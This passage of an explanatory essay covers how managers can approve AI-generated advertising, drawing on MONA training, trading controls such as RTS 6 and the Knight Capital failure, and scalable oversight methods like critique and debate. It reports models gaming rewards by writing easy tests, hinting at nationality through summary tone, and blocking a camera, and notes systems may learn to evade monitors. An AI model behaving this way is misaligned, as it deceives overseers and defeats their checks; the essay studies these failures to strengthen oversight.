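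Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of its later value

Later outcomes don't affect the reward. An edit to the web page would score well only if the overseer thought it was sensible, no matter how many clicks it eventually produced. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

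The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs passed them without solving the whole problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it had not written.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used the summaries to decide whether to approve the loans. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hinted at nationality through the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on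 nationality and were about as accurate as possible without it.

The third was a simple game in which the system was supposed to push one box into a hole but could score twice by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the data released from one version of this game. With ordinary training, the system cheated in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

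Those MONA results relied on an overseer with perfect forecasts. Heath replaced it with models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of them also prevented cheating, but the system behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath trained it for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might help. It is still unclear whether an imperfect overseer, the only kind a brokerage could have, would get both safety and useful work from MONA.

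Even with a good overseer, MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons nobody foresaw. In a game it won against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They consider the method unnecessary for current systems and intend it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

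MONA also would not stop the brokerage's original problem, because writing "guaranteed 8%" and collecting the clicks takes one step, and the method allows immediate rewards. The firm would have to stop rewarding clicks on misleading wording, which requires a person or system to recognise it. The overseer must also judge the plan rather than its results. When the researchers based approval on the outcome of a simulated loan decision, the hints about nationality returned.

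### Does foreseeing a result amount to approving it?

Given this evidence, a manager can foresee that software optimizing for clicks may produce a false promise. One could argue that the manager therefore approved it. The manager chose the objective, could have chosen another, and expected to gain from the clicks. Someone who rewards results and ignores the methods should not be able to deny responsibility for those methods later.

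The scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo shows how much of this argument is right. The bank set high sales targets for its branch staff but forbade them to open accounts without customers' consent. By 2016 it had dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking such rules, and it later estimated that staff might have opened as many as 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. Senior executives had not approved the false accounts in any ordinary sense, since the bank was dismissing people for opening them. But the dismissals were also evidence of the targets' effect, and the bank still kept the targets. In 2020 a regulator banned the former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking, and he agreed to pay $17.5 million.

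There is good reason to hold people responsible for a bad result they could foresee, and better reason if it keeps recurring, but approval requires something more. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people who intend a result will look for another way to achieve it if the first way fails. By that test, the manager did not intend the false promise, because the manager would not have looked for a dishonest advertisement if the software had found only honest ones.

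This defence weakens as the result becomes more certain. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, Britain's highest court held that a jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if he knew his actions were virtually certain to cause it. In the example with 10,000 drafts, a false winner is 99.995% likely. A manager who knew that and launched the campaign anyway could not plausibly call the false promise an accident. The surgeon who accepts a one-in-a-hundred risk of death is in a different position, because nothing in the operation selects for death, whereas a search for clicks selects for whatever attracts people, including false promises.

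Whether a manager who approves an objective has also approved a resulting advertisement depends mostly on how specifically they knew what the software would write. A manager who knows only that "some advertisements may exaggerate" has authorised a risk. Knowing that the software will probably write "guaranteed 8%", and that nothing will stop it, is close to having read the advertisement, so a manager who signs with that knowledge has effectively approved it. Most managers who approve an objective know much less. They have authorised a search and are responsible for its foreseeable results, but they have not approved each result.

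### Constraints, tests and monitoring

The most reliable remedy is to limit what the software can choose from. If the manager has already approved all 4,000 advertisements that a closed template can produce, the objective "maximise clicks" only affects which of them people see. The remaining danger is a skewed audience.

If the software writes freely, the firm can add a checker that rejects false claims, but a strong search will find the checker's mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of false guarantees. One draft in 10,000 is then both false and undetected, and among 10,000 drafts the chance of at least one is

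1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

A checker that catches nine false promises in ten therefore reduces the chance of a false winner from near certainty to only 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the checker would have to catch 99.9% of false promises. Having AI systems criticise each other's output might improve the checker, but the same arithmetic would apply to whatever they missed.

Tests are more informative if the manager reads the top-ranked advertisements instead of a random sample. If the ten false promises do attract the most clicks, they will be at the top of the ranking, and reading the top 50 takes 25 minutes. But a good ranking is hard to get before launch. Reward models can be rough, as Meta's was. A trial that showed each of 10,000 advertisements 100 times would use a million viewings. At the click rates in the first table, the honest 8% advertisement would average 2.5 clicks and the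 false one 4, so chance would put many honest advertisements above false ones.

Monitoring gets easier as the campaign runs, because the software concentrates on fewer advertisements. The firm could require somebody to read each advertisement before it is shown more than 1,000 times, and enforce this with a hard limit in the system. In a campaign of a million viewings, at most 1,000 advertisements could reach that point, and reading them would take a little over eight hours. If the reader caught all ten false promises, people would see them at most 10,000 times in total, compared with 200,000 in the earlier example.

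The firm should also track a measure outside the software's objective, such as complaints or the share of new customers who withdraw their money within a month. If clicks and early withdrawals rise together, the advertisements are probably promising too much. But the firm should be careful about adding that measure to the objective. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a system trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the bad behaviour. A brokerage that rewarded its software for low early withdrawals might get advertisements that hid the withdrawal terms.

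## Approving operating limits: the example of automated trading

A cap on how often an unread advertisement can appear is an operating limit, an enforced bound on what a system may do. Stock markets have relied on such limits for years, because automated trading leaves nobody time to approve each order. When the SEC (2010) adopted its main rule on the subject, trading software could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC calculated what a fault could do if it went unnoticed for two minutes and each order was for 300 shares at $20:

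1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

A person who spent 30 seconds on each of those 120,000 orders would need 1,000 hours. Trading firms therefore approve the software and its operating limits, and let the software choose the orders.

### What a trading firm approves

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, or Market Access Rule, applies to brokerages that can send orders directly to an exchange. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU.

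Suppose a European firm wants software to sell 100,000 shares, now priced at $20, in small pieces over a day. Under RTS 6 it would go through these steps:

1. The firm tests the algorithm away from the live market, to make sure that it does nothing unintended and still works when markets are under stress. A person chosen by senior management then authorises its use.
2. Before launch, the firm sets limits on the price, value and number of orders, the size of the position, and how many securities and markets the algorithm may trade. It might allow no more than 2,000 shares in one order, no more than 100,000 in total and no price below $19.40. Software blocks any order outside the limits before it reaches the exchange.
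3. The trader in charge of the algorithm watches it live, and so does a risk team that does not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem.
4. The firm keeps a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel every order not yet carried out. ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, has explained that a single decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw all its orders or any group of them. The system also disables a strategy that has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on.
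5. Once a year, the firm's risk managers review the algorithms, the controls and the approval process, and senior management approves their report.

The American rule is less detailed but has a similar structure. A brokerage must block orders that exceed its credit or capital limits, have suspicious prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, it must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

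The person who authorises the sale of the 100,000 shares does not know which orders the software will send. But if all the shares sell, the firm will receive at least $1.94 million, which is $60,000 less than they are worth now. As long as the limits work, the person who approves them can calculate the worst price the software could accept, whereas a manager who reads a sample of advertisements can only estimate how many of the others are bad.

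### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares in 2012. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake.

The fault came from an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had completed a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, so nobody noticed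 that the eighth still had Power Peg.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the switch turned on reached the eighth server, and Power Peg began sending small orders without stopping. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares, and lost over $460 million.

A limit on the size of each order would not have prevented this, because the average trade was for only about 99 shares and the error was in the total. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unexplained trades collected, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Those positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the trading almost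 immediately.

Knight relied on people to notice that something was wrong. Its monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, so staff had to remember the limits, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. Before the opening, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

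Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While the orders continued, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. RTS 6, which came later, requires a way to cancel all orders at once. That would have addressed part of this problem, but someone must still decide to use it. A brokerage that runs automated advertising should likewise decide in advance who may stop a campaign and on what evidence.

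### Limits too high to stop anything

Merrill Lynch's limits were connected to its orders but far too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed a single order of 5 million shares, or about 63 days of trading.

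In May 2013 a trader worried that an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum might not go through, and entered another for 150,000 without cancelling the first. According to Fortune (2016), Merrill's controls did not block the orders because they would have allowed an order for 10 million shares. Anadarko's price fell from more than $90 to one cent in less than a second.

SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* explains that senior managers of the trading businesses had chosen many of the limits. These managers had a reason to set high limits, because a blocked order can annoy a customer and lose the firm a commission. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which suggests it could have traded with much tighter limits all along. Merrill agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting or denying the SEC's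 findings, and said its current controls met the rules.

A limit can also be too tight. If Merrill had capped orders for the same stock at 500 shares, traders would have hit the cap constantly and asked for exceptions, and the people granting them would soon have been doing so by habit. The right level depends on what normal orders look like. ESMA expects firms to base their limits on data and to count how often each one blocks an order. A count of zero may mean that all the orders were sound or that the limit is too high to block anything. The firm can find out which by sending a deliberately excessive order through a test system.

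### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered the figure as a number of units instead of a value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the FCA, and passed the other $189 billion to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. Share prices in the Nordic countries fell sharply and recovered within minutes.

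The trader had seen a warning in a pop-up window. Trading firms use hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which a trader can. Citigroup's system displayed both kinds together in that window, according to the Bank of England's penalty notice. The order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override all the soft blocks without looking at the rest.

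Approval fatigue usually develops over many requests, but Citigroup's trader faced hundreds of warnings in one window and could dismiss them all at once. The warnings were also too detailed to be useful. They listed problems with individual lines of the order, when a single warning that the basket was worth $444 billion would have been enough.

The FCA found that Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. Even a very loose limit of $10 billion would have done so. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million in its first case under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it.

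The Nordic crash also prompted ESMA and national regulators to review how firms control their orders. Most firms had controls, but their practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February, gives guidance based partly on that review. The briefing is not binding, but it shows how regulators are likely to interpret the rules.

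ESMA (2026) does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it or get around it by splitting the order. Soft blocks should warn traders at lower thresholds. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order details. At Citigroup, that would have given the trader another chance to notice the mistake.

RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that a control has blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk managers must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. The system therefore keeps item-by-item approval for exceptions, where it works best because they are rare and consequential.

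ESMA also expects limits to apply both to the original order and to the pieces that software splits it into, with a running check on the total of the pieces. At Knight, comparing the number of shares customers had ordered with the number SMARS was trading would have exposed the fault in moments.

### Signing for the controls

Under Rule 15c3-5, the chief executive certifies the firm's controls, not its orders. In March 2012, five months before the losses, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC ruled that this was not enough, because the rule requires the chief executive to certify that the controls themselves comply. It accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive had not noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and the report containing them had a similar mistake.

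Correct wording in the statement the chief executive signed would not have protected Knight. The firm's staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so a properly worded statement would have been false.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. A brokerage would make the same mistake if it responded to a false advertisement only by banning the phrase "guaranteed return".

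The SEC (2016) first charged a chief executive over this certificate in the case of Wilson-Davis, a Utah brokerage. Paul Davis had signed it without being familiar with the rule or knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it. He also hadn't made reasonable enquiries about the firm's annual review or its results. He agreed to pay $25,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

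The SEC expected Davis to know what he was certifying, who did the work and what they had found. It did not fault him for failing to inspect trades. For there to be findings, somebody must have tested the controls, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing as the basis for the certificate. This standard is realistic for anyone who approves limits instead of outputs, and a busy executive could meet it in an afternoon if the staff had done their work.

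In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade with their own money. It found improvements since its last report in 2018, but some firms' annual self-assessments were incomplete, and some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the traders. A senior manager who approves an incomplete assessment is in much the same position as Knight's chief executive.

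### Orders that a trader authorises

Some firms require a trader to authorise orders that an algorithm has prepared. ESMA still classes this as algorithmic trading if an algorithm chose the timing, price, quantity or any other feature of the order apart from the exchange it is sent to. Trading is not algorithmic if the algorithm only tells a trader about an opportunity and the trader then carries out the trade without using an algorithm.

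Under ESMA's reading, a firm must still set limits, monitor trading and keep a way to stop it, even if a person carefully reviews each order. This is stricter than the GDPR, whose ban on solely automated decisions doesn't apply when a person has genuinely reviewed the decision.

ESMA's position makes sense because a trader's approval and an enforced limit catch different mistakes. A trader might notice that an order within every limit is unreasonable on a day when the company has announced a merger. A limit will catch an extra zero that a tired trader overlooks. If approval excused a firm from setting limits, the firm could comply most cheaply by hiring someone to approve orders without checking them. Similarly, a tool that writes 10,000 advertisements with AI still needs to be tested even if a manager signs off on them.

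### When the approved algorithm changes

Approval of an algorithm does not cover later material changes, so firms must approve those too, record them with a date and time, and test the result. ESMA counts a change as material if it may affect the behaviour, risk or regulatory compliance of an algorithm, system or strategy. Its examples include using the algorithm in a new market, switching data suppliers, altering a limit and retraining a machine-learning model. RTS 6 requires the record to show what the change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

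The definition is broad, since almost any modification "may" alter behaviour. Firms will in practice set thresholds, and small changes can then add up. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm whenever a recalibration raises its typical order size by more than 5%. It recalibrates every month, and each time the size goes up by 4%. No single change reaches the threshold, but after a year the orders are

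1.04^12 ≈ 1.60

times their original size, and nobody has tested the algorithm at that size. ESMA warns firms about this kind of drift. One remedy is to compare each new version with the last version the firm tested, instead of the last one it used. After two months the increase would be 1.04² − 1, or about 8%, and the firm would have to retest.

Knight's changes added up in a similar way over nine years. Leaving an unused function on the servers, moving a counter and reusing a switch each seemed harmless to the people who did it.

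Wording can drift too. A language model that rewrites its best-performing advertisement each week might change "aims for steady growth" to "built for steady growth", then to "delivers steady growth" and "guarantees steady growth". A manager who compares each version only with the one before may approve every change. Comparing the latest version with the one the manager originally approved makes the difference obvious.

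A firm also has to decide what counts as one algorithm or strategy. ESMA is concerned that some firms may group many securities and markets into a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. One test and one signature cover too much when a strategy is that broad, but a firm with thousands of strategies has to approve more items than anyone can examine. To address this, ESMA defines a strategy by its decision logic and objective, and requires that the firm can test it separately and recognise its behaviour in the market. By that standard, "the campaign" is too large for the brokerage to approve as one unit if it includes slot-filled templates, recombined headlines and free text, because each can go wrong in its own way.

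### Limits on software that nobody fully understands

ESMA reports that some firms use AI, including neural networks and generative models, to produce trading signals. Conventional software then turns the signals into orders, often without a person in between. Firms should set limits that account for the full range of possible signals, including different signals a model may produce from the same input. The EU AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use of AI, but the EU reviews the list every year.

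ESMA also wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That may be difficult, because researchers still cannot give a complete account of how a large neural network reaches its outputs. Operating limits have a big advantage here, because a rule against selling below $19.40 works equally well whether a simple formula or a neural network chose the price. The person who approves the limit needs to understand what it does and how to enforce it, but can know much less about the model.

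But limits do not settle what the firm is answerable for when software does something unexpected within them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when computer programs make a deal that no person has seen. B2C2 used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's system off from outside prices, and most offers on the exchange disappeared. B2C2's software switched to a fallback price that its programmer had set for such situations. The price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system was automatically closing the accounts of customers who had borrowed to trade, and it bought ether at that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

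Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that nobody would willingly pay so much. Four of the five judges disagreed. B2C2's software was deterministic (it always did the same thing in the same circumstances), so the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when it lacked information, and had not set out to exploit other people's mistakes. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

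The majority's approach resembles judging the scope of an approval by what the approver knew when signing. This works for a fixed program because the programmer's choices explain everything the program does. It would work much less well for a model that learns from data, since its developer may never have considered a given situation or chosen the model's response to it. Mance's approach does not depend on how the software works, and it gives firms no reason to avoid looking at what their software has done. But the case was about whether a contract was valid, and neither approach is a test for whether a manager approved an advertisement.

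### Can advertising copy these limits?

Much of this system could work for the brokerage's 10,000 advertisements:

| Limit in trading | Equivalent in advertising | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order size | No advertisement gets more than 1,000 viewings until someone has read it | A false promise can reach 1,000 people |
| Price limits | A slot for returns accepts only the fund's published figure | The words around the figure can mislead |
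| Cap on the firm's total exposure | All unread advertisements together get no more than 100,000 viewings | Some of those viewings may be of false promises |
| Automatic pause after a set number of runs | The tool stops after writing 500 new versions, until a named person restarts it | The person may restart it out of habit |
| Cancelling all unexecuted orders | One decision pauses every campaign on every platform | People have already read some of the advertisements |
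| Approval of material changes | A new model, prompt, data file or platform setting needs a new sign-off | The platform may change its software without notice |

Knight's losses show why the brokerage needs the cap on total views as well as the cap on each advertisement. If a faulty update put a false promise into all 10,000 advertisements, a cap of 1,000 views each would still allow 10 million views. The cap on the total would hold views to 100,000.

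However, software can check the size of an order without any judgement, and nobody at the firm would dispute that an order for 5,000 shares breaks a limit of 2,000. There is no agreed way to measure how misleading an advertisement is, and even qualified people disagree. FINRA's staff found fault with about a tenth of the filings that firms' own supervisors had approved, though some of those faults were probably technical slips.

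The brokerage could use software that scores each advertisement from 0 to 1 for how misleading it seems, and block anything above 0.2. That would be a hard block in ESMA's sense if nobody on the marketing team could override it. But the limit would apply to the score, which only predicts what some reader would think. "You can't lose" might score 0.1, and the software would then let the slogan through even though it was enforcing the limit correctly.

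Limits on spending are easier to enforce but say little about the harm to customers. In trading, a cap on the size of a position is in the same unit as the loss. If a firm may hold no more than $2 million of shares that it has bought outright, it cannot lose more than $2 million on the shares it holds at any one time. Now suppose an advertisement that promises a guaranteed 8% costs $10 per 1,000 viewings, that 4% of viewings lead to a click, and that one person in 100 who clicks invests $5,000. Then 10,000 viewings cost the brokerage $100 and bring in

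10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $20,000

from four people who believe their money is safe. A daily budget of $100 sounds cautious, but it controls the firm's costs and not its customers' losses.

Trading firms also find out about their mistakes sooner. Knight's staff could see something was wrong when the market opened, but they took 45 minutes to stop it. A false promise looks like success at first, because clicks and new accounts go up. The brokerage may not learn of the problem until the fund falls and customers ask about their guarantee, which could take years.

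The brokerage also has less control over its tools than a trading firm does. ESMA expects a trading firm that uses another company's algorithm to have access to the test records and to be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. An advertiser can pause a campaign on Google or Meta but can't inspect the platform's tests. If the SEC's requirement of "direct and exclusive control" applied to advertising, it would rule out much of today's automated advertising. The brokerage could come closer to meeting that requirement by generating the text with its own tools and switching off the platform's rewriting features.

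The problem of meaning also arises in trading, where some traders place large orders that they intend to cancel, to make others think that demand is high. This is illegal, but the orders can look just like legitimate ones, and no limit on size or price would reliably stop them. RTS 6 deals with such manipulation separately, by requiring firms to run surveillance software that searches their trading for suspicious patterns and produces alerts by the next day. Staff then report anything suspicious to the compliance department, which must assess it and decide whether to tell the exchange or the regulator.

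Even in trading, firms use automatic limits for what software can measure and people for what it can't. The brokerage's manager could approve the caps on viewings, the values allowed in each slot, the record of changes and the procedure for stopping the campaign, knowing exactly what each one rules out. But none would block an advertisement that promises a guaranteed return in words nobody thought to ban. Somebody with enough time, and the authority to take advertisements down, would still have to read those that reach 1,000 viewings.

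## Approving with the help of AI reviewers

A second AI system could do some of that reading and send the manager only the advertisements it flags as doubtful. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods like this, which help people supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too hard to check directly. These methods can make a reviewer faster or better informed, but the manager still signs off on every advertisement the second system did not pass on.

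### Too much to read, or too hard to judge

Scalable oversight has two common definitions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) defined it as the problem of training a system well when people have time to judge only a little of what it does. "Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Under the 2022 definition, even a person with unlimited time might be unable to tell good work from bad.

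The brokerage mainly has a problem of volume. Any competent manager can see that "guaranteed 8%" is false, but there are 10,000 advertisements to read. It would have a problem of difficulty if an advertisement claimed that the fund's structure would cut a customer's tax bill, and a tax lawyer needed a day to check the claim. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains that some researchers at Google DeepMind call work on difficulty "amplified oversight" instead of "scalable oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest large numbers of items. Solving one problem can worsen the other. A ten-page analysis would help the manager judge the tax claim, but nobody could read one for each of the 10,000 advertisements.

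### Critique

In AI critique, one model produces the work and another looks for faults and writes comments. The person sees the work with the comments attached and approves the work itself. Critique mostly helps when the work is hard to judge, though a comment that points to the faulty line also saves time.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer that reads every proposed change to OpenAI's code. It can search the whole codebase and run programs, which helps it catch more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms than a reviewer that sees only the changed lines. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A code change follows 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on changes that people wrote.

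The reviewer keeps some of its doubts to itself, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. In OpenAI's reasoning, a comment is worth making if

chance it is right × cost it saves > cost of checking it + chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

The same rule would make the brokerage's reviewer much less selective. At $60 an hour, 30 seconds of the manager's time costs 50 cents. If a false guarantee would cost the firm $10,000, and a false alarm costs nothing beyond the reading, an advertisement is worth flagging whenever its chance of containing one exceeds

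$0.50 / $10,000 = 1 in 20,000

With ten false promises in 10,000 advertisements, the average chance that an advertisement contains one is 1 in 1,000, or twenty times that. The reviewer would need very good evidence that an advertisement was sound before deciding not to send it to the manager.

Critique also leaves the person to judge the comments. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz described dismissing a comment as wrong, then finding after an hour of work that it was right. A clean review may only mean that the reviewer's confidence was too low for it to comment, but some developers had started to treat one as proof that code was safe.

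### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question and reply to each other's arguments. A judge, who may know much less than either model, then picks the answer that seems right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge would only have to recognise a flaw once the opponent had pointed it out. The judge reads the transcript and may approve an answer without examining the underlying work.

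Suppose two of the brokerage's models debate the slogan "Steady through every storm". One argues that savers will read it as a promise that the fund won't fall, and the other argues that it describes the firm's long history. If each model gets three turns of 100 words, the manager needs about two and a half minutes to read all 600 words. Debating all 10,000 advertisements would take the manager over 400 hours, five times as long as reading the advertisements. Debate can help with a few hard cases, but it gives the manager even more to read unless another AI system judges the debates.

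Early experiments gave mixed results. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, but otherwise it did not consistently beat asking the judges directly. A simpler method looked promising in 2022, when Bowman's group found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the original gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. This strategy works less well as models come to know more than their overseers.

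Recchia's group then gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and its initial answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. After talking to it, they were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its initial answer. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones where an approver can improve the result. They also moved less toward the model's answer in general.

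*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for debate. It reports five experiments with 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single model argued for an answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

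Debate therefore moved people toward the truth, even though many had started out with a false belief. But a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and the percentages imply only 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% accuracy is better than chance. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy.

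AI judges would remove the limit on volume, but debate did not reliably make them more accurate. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A firm planning to use an AI judge would have to test the particular model.

### Weak overseers and strong systems

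Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They had models play four games and gave each model ratings like those of chess players. In each game, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues also rated each model's general ability and measured how much it carried over into each game. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. A person at the start of the chain would directly approve only the first model.

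With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate, with the overseer as judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden liar | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden fault planted in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape its monitor | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate's rate as the highest of the four games, which is true but misleading. A judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the judge was barely better than guessing. Results were more hopeful on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. Every player was an AI model,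 so the experiment can't show how a human manager would do.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

An AI system can also divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can check. "Our low-cost fund has beaten inflation for five years" contains a claim about fees and a claim about returns in each of five years. The manager sees a list of these claims with the evidence for each, and approves them one by one. This makes each judgement easier, but the manager relies on the AI to list every claim. Checking claims separately can also miss what they imply together. "Returns of 8% last year" and "Your savings are protected" would both pass as separate claims, but together they could suggest that the returns are protected too.

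Jain and colleagues tested a system of this kind on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users. The system split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The share of runs that agreed with this verdict served as its confidence. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict on 1,638 sentences and sent the 280 with the lowest confidence to people:

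| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One person each | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI system | 87.7% |
| The AI system, with a majority of people judging the 280 | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's search results and quotations shown to the people | 91.3% |

Sending the doubtful cases to people reduces the number they have to review, and splitting each sentence and finding evidence makes each case easier to judge. The combination did better than either people or AI working alone. The people judging the 280 did best when they saw the evidence without the AI's conclusion. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on those it had got wrong. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, as in a short debate, did not help.

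In a later round, when the people were more practised, sending them the doubtful sentences gave an accuracy of 90.3%, still better than people or AI working alone. But the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than with no assistance. A firm would therefore need to keep checking whether its assistant still helped. It would also need more than one manager, because the best result relied on several people judging each doubtful sentence.

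### The 9,800 advertisements the manager never saw

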